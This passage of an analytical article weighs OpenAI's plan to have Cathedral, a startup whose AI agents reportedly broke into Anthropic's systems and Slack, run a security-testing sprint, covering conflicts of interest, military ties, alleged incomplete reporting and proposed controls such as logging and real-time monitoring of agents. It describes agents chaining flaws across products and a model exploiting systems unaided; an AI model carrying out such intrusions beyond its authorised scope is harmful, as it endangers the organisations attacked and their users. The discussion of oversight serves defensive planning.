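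The coverage of Cathedral contains no comparable allegation against Kliger, Luke Farritor or Jack Stein.

In the founders' favour, people who have worked with them in government still trust them. The Pentagon gave Kliger a senior data job after his time at DOGE, and at least three federal agencies have contracts with Cathedral. But those decisions came from the same administration that created DOGE, so they are not an independent check. OpenAI could do its own check by reading the court records on the Treasury matter and asking Elez what happened, or it could keep him away from personal data during the sprint. It has not said whether Elez will take part.

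### Elez's posts

One of the racist posts on the account linked to Elez read "Normalize Indian hate", according to Wright. After Elez resigned from DOGE, Vice President JD Vance spoke up for him, and Musk replied that he would bring Elez back.

The posts are weak evidence about security, because they do not show that Elez would leak a customer's data or hide a finding. But they matter for the working relationship, because Cathedral's researchers will work directly with OpenAI's engineers, who presumably include people of Indian descent. A sprint depends on engineers telling the testers frankly which parts of a system are old and badly written. An engineer who feels insulted by having to work with Elez's company may tell them less.

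Musk defended Elez by arguing that people deserve forgiveness. That is a respectable view, but it does not oblige OpenAI to choose Cathedral when OpenAI already works with other companies, such as SpecterOps. OpenAI could leave Elez out of the sprint, but he would still benefit as a co-founder.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then moved to keep the company out of federal systems and labelled it a "supply chain risk", as Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported. Despite the label, the National Security Agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos model. A judge has since called the blacklisting illegal, according to a report that Yildirim links to.

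Kliger was the Pentagon's chief data officer at the time and reportedly took part in the dispute, though what he did is not public. A few months after he left, his new company broke into Anthropic's systems, and its report on the weaknesses circulated within the same administration. Anthropic could reasonably wonder about the motive. Some sources say Cathedral wanted to expose an industry-wide problem, which would be a more innocent motive, and the weaknesses were real either way.

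OpenAI was on better terms with the Pentagon. By the end of March it had agreed to put its models on classified military networks, according to CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces Safety-First AI Pact with US Department of War* (2026). The agreement ruled out domestic surveillance of people in the US and the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently, which were much the same limits as Anthropic had set.

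According to the dates on his LinkedIn page, Kliger was still in office when OpenAI announced that agreement, and his job involved working with the leading AI companies. He may therefore have dealt with OpenAI as a customer about half a year before it became his partner. People often move from government to industry, and there is no evidence that either side did the other a favour. Still, OpenAI could reduce the doubt by explaining who proposed Cathedral and whether it considered other firms.

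A more practical conflict is that Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's Slack messages about advanced models in October, and its researchers will now work beside engineers at OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Even a remark over lunch, such as "others gave up on that", could do damage. None of the coverage suggests that this has happened. OpenAI has good reason to prevent it, because receiving a competitor's trade secrets could lead to a lawsuit. It could ask Cathedral to confirm in writing that it has deleted everything from Anthropic, and keep researchers who read those messages off the project.

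### Investors with interests on both sides

Cathedral's lead investors are Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. If either also owns OpenAI shares, it stands to gain from both companies. OpenAI does not address this in its announcement.

Shared owners would not necessarily make the testing worse, since an investor in OpenAI has good reason to want its systems secure. But if Cathedral found a serious weakness a month before OpenAI offered its shares to the public, an investor in both companies might prefer a gentler or later report. Cathedral's directors could also learn things about OpenAI that would be useful to other AI companies in their firms' portfolios. A rule that keeps detailed findings from Cathedral's board, which has little need for them, would deal with most of this.

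OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz also have a political connection through Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz backs the group, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised it $50 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) says that Brockman has since withdrawn his support after a backlash. The connection shows that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz wanted some of the same election results, but it is poor evidence about why OpenAI chose Cathedral.

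### A military supplier inside an AI company

Cathedral reportedly wants to build both offensive and defensive tools for the US military. During the sprint, it would learn where OpenAI's security is weak.

Some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly. If Cathedral finds a missing check in ChatGPT, the finding is useless to an attacker once OpenAI fixes it. Other knowledge stays useful for years, such as which team approves access to the research computers or which alerts people tend to ignore at night. Chinese AI companies probably organise some of this in similar ways, so a firm that has spent weeks attacking OpenAI should be better at planning an attack on one of them. The US military may welcome that, but OpenAI's foreign customers may object.

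Flaws in products that OpenAI buys from other companies are a harder case, because a military customer might want Cathedral to keep those flaws secret. Cathedral says it alerted the makers of the software it exploited in October, which is reassuring, but a contract should still require it to report such flaws to the makers.

Cathedral would also become a target. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to steal a list of OpenAI's weaknesses from a startup a few months old than to discover them itself.

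OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has not said whether Cathedral will get Astra or a weaker model. With Astra, the researchers could test much more thoroughly, but they could also save records of how the model carried out its attacks and use them to improve their own agents.

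But Cathedral is not the US government's only route to such models. In April, Axios reported that OpenAI was briefing federal agencies and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on its then-current cyber model. According to EconoTimes, security firms in OpenAI's partner programme keep control of its cyber models, and their customers get no direct access. Cathedral may or may not belong to that programme, but a similar rule would stop it from lending OpenAI's models to a military customer, though not from selling what it had learned with them.

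### Anthropic's complaint about broken rules

Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which Cathedral disputes, and that the researchers did not report everything they did. Logan Graham, Anthropic's cybersecurity lead, wrote on X that the approach was "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in other companies' products, Wright reported.

The complaint about scope should worry OpenAI least, because a contract can name exactly which systems the researchers may attack. OpenAI can also get permission from the other companies involved.

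Incomplete reporting is the most serious objection to Cathedral, because a client has to know everything its testers touched. A contract that requires a full account doesn't guarantee a truthful one. The charge remains unproven, but OpenAI does not have to settle it before the sprint if it can check Cathedral's account itself. Suppose the agents open 4,000 files in a week and Cathedral's report lists 3,950. With its own complete record, OpenAI can find the other 50 in minutes and ask about them.

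### Controls that would reduce the risks

OpenAI has not published the terms of Cathedral's work, so the public cannot tell which controls apply. It has described its controls for other outsiders in more detail. On 16 November it announced that four organisations that study or evaluate AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site environment, oversight, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication rules.

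Those assessors examine how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, while Cathedral will attack computer systems. Cathedral's work is at least as sensitive, so OpenAI would struggle to explain why Cathedral should get looser rules.

| Control | What it would do | Closest practice OpenAI has described |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Keep researchers out of systems they do not need | Restrictions on sensitive work; a stronger cyber model only for Daybreak's higher tier |
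| Isolated copies | Let agents attack a service without touching users' data | Temporary test copies in the Defense Factory |
| Logging | Show what the agents opened, whatever Cathedral reports | Monitoring of the agents that run its cyber models |
| Supervised sessions | Put someone in the room who can stop a test | Cathedral will work alongside OpenAI's teams; embedded assessors get a secure site |
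| Vetting and disclosure of conflicts | Identify risky people and divided loyalties beforehand | Checks on Daybreak Red users; conflict disclosures for embedded assessors |
| Limits on keeping findings | Stop Cathedral from reusing or losing what it learned | Publication and disclosure periods for embedded assessors |

To limit access, OpenAI should give Cathedral's researchers narrower permissions than its employees have. If they got ordinary staff accounts for a code repository as open as the one Reuters' sources described, they would see far more than they needed.

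Too many restrictions would make the test worse. Real intruders do not limit themselves to a list of approved systems, and Cathedral succeeded at Anthropic by moving between connected systems. OpenAI could start with isolated copies and open up live systems one at a time, once it has seen how the researchers behave. The case for letting Cathedral attack the products and office software in this way is good. Access to the storage that holds the model weights is much harder to justify, at least in a first project, because a single mistake there could be impossible to undo.

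Logging should be easier for OpenAI than it was for Anthropic. If Cathedral uses OpenAI's models on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI can record every instruction and every file an agent opens. OpenAI has been building tools for this since at least March 2025, when it described a system for watching and controlling its agents' actions in real time. The record would have gaps if Cathedral also ran its own agents elsewhere. OpenAI could forbid that, but it might then lose the methods that made Cathedral worth inviting.

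Supervision has a similar limit, because an engineer at the next desk can stop a person who opens the wrong folder but cannot follow 50 agents at once. For agents, OpenAI would need automatic controls that block access to certain data, with a person deciding on exceptions.

Vetting would catch only some problems. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI had presumably checked this person before hiring, so background checks alone are not enough for visitors either. But OpenAI already takes a similar risk with its own staff, since it trusts many employees with access that a visiting Cathedral researcher would have for only a few weeks.

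Limits on keeping findings would do the most to address concerns about Cathedral's military business. OpenAI could require the researchers to store their notes only on OpenAI's machines, delete any copies when the sprint ends, and not use records of the sessions to train Cathedral's own agents. It could also require them to wait before working for a competing AI company. Such promises are hard to enforce because people remember what they have seen, but OpenAI can make that knowledge less valuable by fixing the flaws before the researchers leave.
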